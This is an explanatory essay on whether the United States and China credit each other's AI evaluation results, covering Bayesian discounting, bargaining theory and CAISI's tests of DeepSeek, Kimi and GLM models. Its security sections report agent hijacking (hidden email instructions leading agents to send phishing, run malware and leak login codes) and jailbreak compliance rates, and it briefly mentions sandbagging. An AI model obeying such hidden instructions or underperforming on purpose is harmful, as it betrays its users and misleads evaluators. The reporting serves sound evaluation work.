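# Whether the United States and China accept each other's AI evaluation results as evidence of risk

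## Why a rival's test result may not count as evidence

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. In the United States and China, government institutes, AI companies and research groups test advanced models, and some also test the other country's models. They look for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use, and for safeguards that fail when a user tries to get around them. Officials and companies can use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or warn people about it.

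Many of the dangers of AI would affect both countries. A model that helps criminals break into hospital networks helps them in both Ohio and Henan. Each country would therefore benefit from taking the other's sound results seriously, but each tends to doubt what the other reports. Some of that doubt may be prejudice and some is good reasoning, and it is hard for an outsider to tell them apart.

### Capability and safety

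A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including harmful things. A safety evaluation measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists manipulation and stays within its instructions. A model that can produce a working computer attack may still refuse everyone who requests one, and a model that complies with every such request may lack the skill to produce an attack that works.

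Refusals also make a model's ability harder to measure. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards so that the testers can assess capabilities thoroughly. A tester in Beijing who uses the public version of the same model may get a much lower capability score, even if neither tester made a mistake.

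*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four methods of testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model's safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help on a task with people who do not. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a goal and watch how far it gets over many steps.

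A model's test score depends on elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out the model's full ability. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling language models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks. A tester who left out that instruction would have reported a weaker model. A low score can therefore reflect a weak model, a tester who made little effort, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A high score overstates a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data. Testers guard against this with a held-out benchmark, a set of questions they keep private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents a rival from inspecting the questions.

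### Who does the testing

The US government tests AI models through CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. The UK government does so through UK AISI, its AI Security Institute. In China, several laboratories and institutes test models, and CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, groups them in a network that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Z.ai test their own models. Independent evaluators include the American non-profit METR and the security company Gray Swan.

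NIST says one of CAISI's jobs is to defend American technology companies abroad when other countries try to impose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" on their products. It also says one purpose of CAISI's agreements with developers is to gain a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A Chinese official who suspects CAISI of taking sides can cite these statements, although they don't show that its measurements are wrong. An American official can raise the same objection to CnAISDA, which represents China abroad.

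The Western testers also work together. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI published with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several leading developers. A reader in Beijing could reasonably count this group as one source, even though an American reader would see a broad coalition.

### Four links between a result and a response

Before a rival acts on a published result, it has to accept four separate claims:

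- The measurement is right.
- The measurement shows danger.
- The danger is shared, so that it threatens the rival as well.
- The proposed remedy is not a ploy.

American testers might report that a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run) complied with most of their requests for attack code, and recommend that developers stop releasing such models. If engineers in Beijing repeated the test and got the same result, they would accept the measurement. They may still think that any textbook contains similar code, so the model's compliance poses no particular danger. Or they may agree that the code is dangerous but think the danger falls on American companies. Or they may accept that Chinese networks are just as open to attack, but notice that the recommendation would take free Chinese models off a market where American firms sell theirs. For this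 last reason, a government could accept all of the report's technical findings and still do nothing.

If a government considers each of the four claims 80% likely, given that the ones before it hold, it should consider all four together only about 41% likely. The result can therefore fail to persuade that government even if nobody in it is stubborn.

A government's actions are a poor guide to whether it believes a rival's test report. It may tighten its own rules for domestic reasons while rejecting the report, or take the report seriously in private while denouncing it in public. Establishing which claims it accepts requires more specific evidence, such as a repeat of the test or an official reply to a particular number.

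### How much a doubtful source should count

Doubting a source is different from ignoring it. Discounting means changing one's estimate of a risk less than a result would warrant if its source were trusted. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right amount:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the model is dangerous before seeing the report, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the chance that this tester reports danger when the model is dangerous, divided by the chance that it reports danger when the model is safe.

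In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A tester it trusts reports danger in 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. If that tester reports danger, the likelihood ratio is 9, the posterior odds are 2.25, and the probability of danger rises to 69%. If the same report comes from a rival it distrusts, who reports danger in 95% of dangerous cases but also in 70% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.36 and the probability rises only to 25%.

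A third tester has something to lose by reporting danger, such as a developer testing its own product. It reports only 60% of real dangers, but it raises a false alarm in only 5% of safe cases. It is therefore 12 times as likely to report danger when the danger is real as when it is not, and its report raises the probability of danger to 75%, higher than the trusted tester's report does. Such a report is a finding against interest, a result that is harder to dismiss as self-serving because it goes against its publisher's interests.

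| Tester | Reports danger if the model is dangerous | Reports danger if the model is safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a report of danger | Probability of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Suspect rival | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% | 4% |
| Tester with something to lose | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% | 10% |

The suspect rival catches more real dangers than the trusted tester does, and its warnings are weaker evidence only because it so often raises false alarms. A rival therefore gains little credibility by proving that its tests are sensitive. It has to show that it would have reported a clean result if it had found one.

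The last column uses the same rule for a tester who reports no danger. An all-clear from the suspect rival lowers the probability to 4%, almost as low as an all-clear from the trusted tester, because the rival was looking for faults and found none. An institute that is an excellent source on one question can therefore be nearly worthless on another, depending on which answer its government wanted.

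Repeated reports from a suspect rival add less evidence than they seem to. It would take eight independent reports from the rival to outweigh one from the trusted tester. Reports from institutes that share a motive or methods are not independent, so eight of them would not be enough.

A government may stay calm after a report because it discounts the source or because it already thought the danger very unlikely, and an outsider cannot tell which from the reaction alone. With a prior of 5% instead of 20%, even the trusted tester's report raises the probability of danger to only 32%. It is also hard to judge whether a report is "against interest", because motives are often mixed. A developer who announces that its own model can break into computer networks invites regulation but also advertises a very powerful product. If readers think the advertisement has value to the developer, they should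 raise their estimate of the false alarm rate. Raising it from 5% to 30% lowers the likelihood ratio from 12 to 2, and with a prior of 20%, the probability of danger is then 33%.

### Why governments have reason to misreport

The suspect rival's 70% was an assumption, and international relations theory offers a reason for making it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a puzzle. Wars are costly, so two rational states should always be able to find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Why do they sometimes miss it? One of Fearon's two main answers is that each state has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, together with an incentive to misrepresent it. (The other is that states cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain.)

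A state may exaggerate its capability or resolve to deter a challenge or win a concession. It may also conceal them if revealing them would make it vulnerable, spoil a surprise attack or make it look like the aggressor. The same reasoning largely applies to AI testing. A government has reason to overstate the faults of a rival's models, since foreign customers may then buy elsewhere, and to understate the faults of its own. It may want to boast about its most capable models or keep quiet about them, and a foreign reader has to guess which it is doing.

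Fearon next considers what a state can learn from a rival's announcement when the rival loses nothing by making it. Suppose state A is about to make a demand of state B and does not know how hard B would resist. If some announcement would lead A to demand less, B would make it whether or not it was true. A knows this, so it learns nothing, makes the same demand whatever B announces, and runs the same risk of war as if B had kept silent. In the formula above, the likelihood ratio is 1.

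The German government reasoned this way in July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote to London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon argues that such warnings had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to bluff. Discounting the warnings was defensible given what Berlin knew, but Russia was not bluffing, and the result was disastrous. A government that has good reasons to dismiss a rival's warning about AI could make the same error.

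A costly signal would have worked better, meaning one whose costs might deter a state with less resolve or capability from sending it. Fearon names five common examples: building arms, mobilizing an army, signing a treaty with an ally, keeping soldiers in another country, and having leaders commit themselves so publicly that voters or rivals at home will punish them if their words prove false. Spending fifty million dollars on an evaluation does not make its result more believable, because a dishonest tester could spend the same amount. Publishing the test so that the rival can rerun it does, because this does little harm to an honest tester and a great deal to a dishonest one. A developer also sends a costly signal if it withholds a profitable model from sale after a bad result, provided that it had no other reason to hold the model back.

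But openness can also weaken the side that discloses information, as Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence and knew Japan's own army better, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. The Russians might have compromised if they had known what the Japanese knew. But they had no reason to believe a bare announcement about the quality of Japanese troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win.

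AI testers are often least willing to share the details that would make their results believable. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a rival could use elicitation techniques directly to improve its own systems, and that a numerical test for a dangerous ability could guide anyone trying to build it. Tests of cyberattack skills may also reveal sensitive information. Partly for these reasons, the researchers consider evaluations a harder area for rivals to cooperate on than shared protocols or verification research.

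Fearon's argument applies most strongly to test results that outsiders cannot repeat. Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, so a false report about one risks exposure in a way that a false statement of Russia's intentions in 1914 did not. Fearon's model also describes two states dividing something both want, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If both governments fear the same accident or the same criminals, they have less reason to deceive each other, and their statements alone can be informative. Fearon allows, too, that states that deal with each other repeatedly, in similar enough circumstances, can build a reputation that makes their statements credible.

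Even if both governments believe a test result and agree that a model is dangerous, each may still expect the other to cheat on any limit. This is a commitment problem, Fearon's other mechanism. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and considers commitment the more serious problem. Better testing does not solve it unless the tests can also show whether each side is keeping to the agreed limit.

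### When the proposal comes from an adversary

Psychologists have found that people rate the same proposal lower when they believe an adversary made it. This tendency, known as reactive devaluation, looks similar to the calculated discount described so far but may be less rational. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in the late 1980s, and *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses it as a barrier to settling disputes.

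In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers, changing only the plan's supposed author. When they attributed it to President Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it favourable to the United States or even-handed. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Most of the gap between the two leaders therefore came from Gorbachev's name, which lowered the figure by 36 points relative to the analysts, while Reagan's raised it by 10.

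*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. The effect extended to domestic rivals. Jewish hawks, but not doves, saw a proposal attributed to Israel's own dovish government as relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries.

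The pedestrians were not necessarily mistaken. A pedestrian cannot work out what an arms treaty would do to the balance of forces, and Gorbachev's support for it is some evidence that it suited the Soviet Union. This is an everyday use of the likelihood ratio. The Reagan and Gorbachev figures cannot separate a sensible inference about the proposal's author from dislike of him, and discounting between governments will usually involve an unknown amount of each.

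There are larger differences between these experiments and a government's assessment of a rival's test. The pedestrians had a few moments, no technical staff and nothing at stake. A government can have specialists study a foreign report for a month and, if the model is open-weight, repeat the test. Discussion among colleagues may not reduce the bias, though. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and two related biases. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference, and diverse groups showed about as much bias as uniform ones. But these experimental groups also lacked the expertise, intelligence reports and career risks of people who advise a president or a Politburo.

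The experiments also concerned proposals, whereas a test result is a measurement. A treaty's value to a country depends partly on what the other side intends to do with it, but no one's intentions affect whether a model produced working attack code in forty trials out of fifty, and a sceptic can check that result by repeating the trials. If reactive devaluation carries over to AI testing, it should be strongest when a rival proposes a remedy and weakest when it reports a measurement that the other side can repeat.

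## American government tests of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing tests of Chinese models in September 2025, on instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. It has since reported on models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Nearly all of them were open-weight when CAISI tested them. (The body has since become CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the reports discussed here carry the old name.)

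### The first DeepSeek report

The first report compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's official summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The report covered capability, security, political content and cost. A reader could reasonably trust its findings in one of these areas and not in another.

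The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where CAISI found that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". For software engineering, this appears to be a relative figure, because the gap on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 12 percentage points (66.7% for Opus 4 and 54.8% for V3.1). The gap was much larger on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American model led by only about one point.

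The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email. In jailbreaking, a user words a harmful request to get around the model's refusals. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

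CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It also found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called this a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A reader in Beijing could infer that the Commerce Department wanted a particular answer, and should then assume a higher false alarm rate. But Lutnick's remarks don't affect whether R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, and anyone with the model and a jailbreak can check that figure.

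NIST's summary groups "security and censorship" together as shortcomings that may put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. This gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss both findings. Software companies in Shenzhen and Seattle both want an agent that ignores instructions hidden in an email, but they don't have the same interest in a model that contradicts the Chinese government. Chinese developers also have to follow content rules on some political topics, so DeepSeek might not be able to improve its censorship score without breaking Chinese law.

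### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its next report in December 2025, on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. The report covered capability, censorship and adoption, but did not include hijacking tests, jailbreaking tests or a cost comparison.

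CAISI described Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. Its own scores are slightly more favorable than that description. Kimi only equalled V3.1 on Cybench, at 40%, but it scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. On SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, Kimi scored 93.1%, the highest of any model in the comparison, while GPT-5 scored 91.8%. A Chinese reader could accept all of these scores and still object to CAISI's wording.

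The censorship results varied with the language of the question, so a single score for a model would be misleading. CAISI scored each model by the average share of Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September and warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

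### How far behind was DeepSeek V4?

The clearest numerical dispute is over DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI tested in April 2026. Results in DeepSeek's technical report, on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, showed V4 to be about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

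A model can score poorly because the tester ran it badly. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This makes a basic error in running the model unlikely. It does not rule out problems in tests where the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, because those scores also depend on the software around the model and on how much text CAISI allowed it to process. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. It gave every model the same software and budget, but that software can suit some models better than others.

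Another objection is that CAISI picked the benchmarks on which V4 did worst. CAISI says it committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not drop a benchmark after seeing V4 score well. That is a real safeguard, but CAISI could still have chosen a suite it already expected to favour American models. DeepSeek also has to take CAISI's word for the commitment, because the report cites no dated public record of it.

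CAISI's suite had nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out: PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software tools between programming languages, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
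| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
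| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 was within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks, including four where it was slightly ahead, so DeepSeek's claim of near-parity with Opus 4.6 is reasonable for those six. CAISI's estimate of a much longer lag comes from the other three, where V4 was 14 to 17 points behind.

V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, and 44% on PortBench, whose questions could not have been in its training data. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may simply be harder, and so better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Training on the public questions could still have contributed to the drop in either model, but the scores can be explained without it.

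### From test scores to months

To turn nine scores into one rating, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. The method treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

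pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model's odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The model has an even chance when the two are equal. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by 10. The ratio for two models is therefore

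odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

A 200-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to 3. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points above V4, so its odds were about 3 times V4's. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, so its odds were about 14 times V4's, or about 12 times using CAISI's rounded figure. The 51-point difference between V4 and GPT-5.4 mini is within the margin of error.

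Under these ratios, on a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. On an easy task that V4 solves 95% of the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 98% of the time and GPT-5.5 more than 99%. A company that tests its model mostly on easy tasks can therefore report accurately that the model scores almost as high as much stronger rivals.

The formula assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task, but in the table V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and did much worse on the puzzles. The overall rating therefore depends on how much each benchmark counts. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counted for a fifth of the total, and PortBench counted for a tenth. The three benchmarks on which V4 trailed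 Opus 4.6 by a wide margin thus made up half of the total. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

Equal weights are a natural choice, and nothing suggests that CAISI chose them to hurt DeepSeek. But a tester who cared mainly about mathematics and science would have found a much shorter lag. The eight-month estimate is a sound summary of this suite, but DeepSeek could accept every score in the suite and still reject the estimate.

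The American motive is also less obvious than Lutnick's remarks suggest. A long Chinese lag helps a government that wants to sell American models, but a short one is more useful for alarming Congress. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead was "closer to three months". If CAISI had wanted to make V4 look threatening, it could have endorsed DeepSeek's own figures. The V4 report contained no security or censorship tests, so on balance it was reassuring about the model's danger.

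### Findings in the Chinese companies' favour

CAISI's cost finding reversed between the two DeepSeek reports. For V4, it looked for an American model that was neither significantly worse on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token (a short piece of text, the unit developers charge by), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures. Even so, because CAISI's department promotes American AI, the finding is evidence that CAISI does not always report what its minister would like.

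CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July after a pause in CAISI's publications in June, found that GLM-5.2 was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but in cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI also reported that it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, which helped the Chinese company because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

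Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, again because of PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The six-month lag is not directly comparable with V4's eight months because CAISI changed the test suite. It removed ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. V4 had trailed Opus 4.6 by the widest margin on ARC-AGI-2, so removing it may have made Chinese models look closer to the frontier.

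GLM-5.2's security findings were much better than DeepSeek's in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It then used a program that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak.

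GLM-5.2's safeguards also failed in other areas. The model never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so a higher score does not show that the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

The comparison with American models was also uneven. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and the Opus models with the safety systems their developers place around them, including separate programs that screen requests, but tested GLM-5.2 without any such additions. This is fair for judging what a criminal gets by downloading the model, and CAISI points out that users who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway. It is less fair for comparing how carefully the companies trained their models. Z.ai could also say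 that its own online service might behave differently, which CAISI concedes.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, one week after Moonshot released the model. The testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

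In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in about 20. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. They listed as limits that the simulated network had no defenders and that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report and 21% in CAISI's report a few days earlier. Small differences between testers' results can come from how they set up the test.

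Neither of CAISI's July reports included a test of political narratives, so a Chinese engineer would find them easier to take seriously than the first report. NIST's list of publications also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August.

### What a Chinese laboratory could repeat

Seven of the nine benchmarks in the V4 report are public. A Chinese laboratory with suitable chips could download V4, run those seven and compare its scores with CAISI's. It could not run the other two, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so DeepSeek has to trust CAISI's scores on them.

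The Chinese side can check most of what CAISI reports about ability, but much less of what it reports about safeguards. In the GLM-5.2 report, the tests most directly related to danger, which covered hijacking, malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology questions, were all private. A Chinese laboratory could build similar tests, and if GLM-5.2 answered its biology questions just as readily, that would support CAISI's finding. But if the results differed, nobody outside CAISI could tell whether the difference came from the model or the questions.

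A laboratory in Beijing could not fully check the American scores in these comparisons. For the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI used American models with their outer safety systems switched off, and the public cannot get those versions. The laboratory could confirm GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench but not the higher American score beside it. This may not matter much for judging risk, since the danger from GLM-5.2 depends on what it can do and not on its rank. But the claim that China is some number of months behind also depends on the American scores.

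### Political answers and the two judges

Vals AI, an independent American testing company, re-examined the political findings by asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in several languages and with different descriptions of the user. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that Chinese models are less consistently pro-government than commonly portrayed. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed areas of abuse. This fits CAISI's finding that censorship varies a good deal by model and language.

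Vals counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", or takes the side of government authority. Vals is open about the perspective it uses, but an accurate answer can still agree with an official position, so a Chinese official could accept that the models gave these answers and deny that the score measures a fault.

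These tests often use an AI model to judge the answers, and the country where the judge was developed might also affect the results. In one study, an American and a Chinese model judged the same answers to politically sensitive questions and agreed on 97.9% of them. If the result holds more widely, it counters the complaint that American judge models are biased against Chinese models' answers.

The agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, for three reasons. First, judges will often agree by chance when most answers belong in the same category. If 95% of the answers did, two judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 90.5% of the time. Second, the judges may not be independent. American security agencies allege that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and a judge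 trained that way might have picked up American habits of judgement. Third, two judges who apply the same definition can agree on every answer even if the definition is unfair. The study provides evidence about whether the measurement is right, but the governments mostly disagree about whether it shows a danger.

### Replies to CAISI's reports

DeepSeek appears not to have replied publicly to either of CAISI's reports on its models, even though the V4 report contradicted DeepSeek's own figures. Moonshot and Z.ai also appear to have been silent. No Chinese ministry seems to have disputed a particular score, and no laboratory in either country seems to have published a full repeat of CAISI's tests. DeepSeek has published its own safety tests, but these are Chinese evaluations rather than a reply to CAISI.

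DeepSeek's silence is hard to interpret. The company may have repeated the public tests, found that CAISI was right and decided not to say so. It might have thought that a reply would only draw attention to the report. Or nobody there may have considered an American government document worth a week of an engineer's time. The first report was received more easily in the United States, where Axios quoted one reaction that it "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models, as one would expect from readers who already thought the danger likely.

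There is a fuller Chinese reaction to a report from outside the government. On 12 June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines*, an assessment of China's advanced AI (CNAS, 2026). *Red Lines* counted at least seven Chinese developers whose systems "pose serious national security challenges for the United States", and argued that the Communist Party treats advanced AI as essential to modernising its military.

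A Chinese translation appeared in September on the business news site Huxiu, as 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The headline calls the report a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing ground on two fronts. The summary at the top repeats the figures favorable to Chinese developers: a lag of only 3 to 12 months, prices up to 17 times lower than those of similar American models, and programming scores within 5 to 10 points of the leaders. It also includes the more worrying result that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, where the human average was 22.6%, and notes that such ability could serve harmful as well as peaceful purposes.

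The editors' introduction interprets the figures differently, calling the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and telling readers that it does not represent objective fact. The editors say the various "security threats" serve to lobby the American government into suppressing China. Of the four claims that a rival must accept before it acts, they readily repeated much of the first, the measurements, and openly rejected the last, that the remedy is not a ploy. They did not dispute the virology score or discuss whether a model with that score might endanger people in China. This is one magazine's introduction and not a government position, but it shows unusually clearly which parts of an American assessment the editors accepted.

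*Red Lines*, a CNAS paper, called for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and for allies to take collective measures. CAISI needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and its one-week assessment of Kimi K3 had to base the overall rating on a single benchmark. A 72-hour deadline would probably leave less time for the checks that make CAISI's work credible, such as reproducing a developer's reported score.

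### The order to remove DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates the order to 26 June, while *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives 24 July, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July. CAISI had published its two reports on DeepSeek before the earliest of these dates.

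DHS based the order mainly on where the data goes. It wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the government wide access to companies' systems, and that what federal employees type into DeepSeek's applications could end up in Chinese hands. It added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny's list of sources in the order's footnotes includes DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report (probably *DeepSeek Unmasked*) and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, but not CAISI's tests. The list may be incomplete, and DHS also relied on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and "affiliated evidence", so CAISI's work could have contributed to the decision.

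The omission would be odd, because the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. A firm that runs V4 on its own servers in Virginia need not send any data to China, so DeepSeek's privacy policy and the flaws in its iPhone app would not matter there. CAISI's hijacking results would still matter, because they concern how the model itself behaves. They would not support the point about malware, though, because the hijacked agents downloaded malware at an attacker's direction, which does not show that the model itself contains malware.

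The order is therefore weak evidence of whether Washington acts on its own evaluations, and it gave Beijing no test result to examine. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". Her complaint was about the order itself and did not depend on how easily DeepSeek's models could be hijacked.

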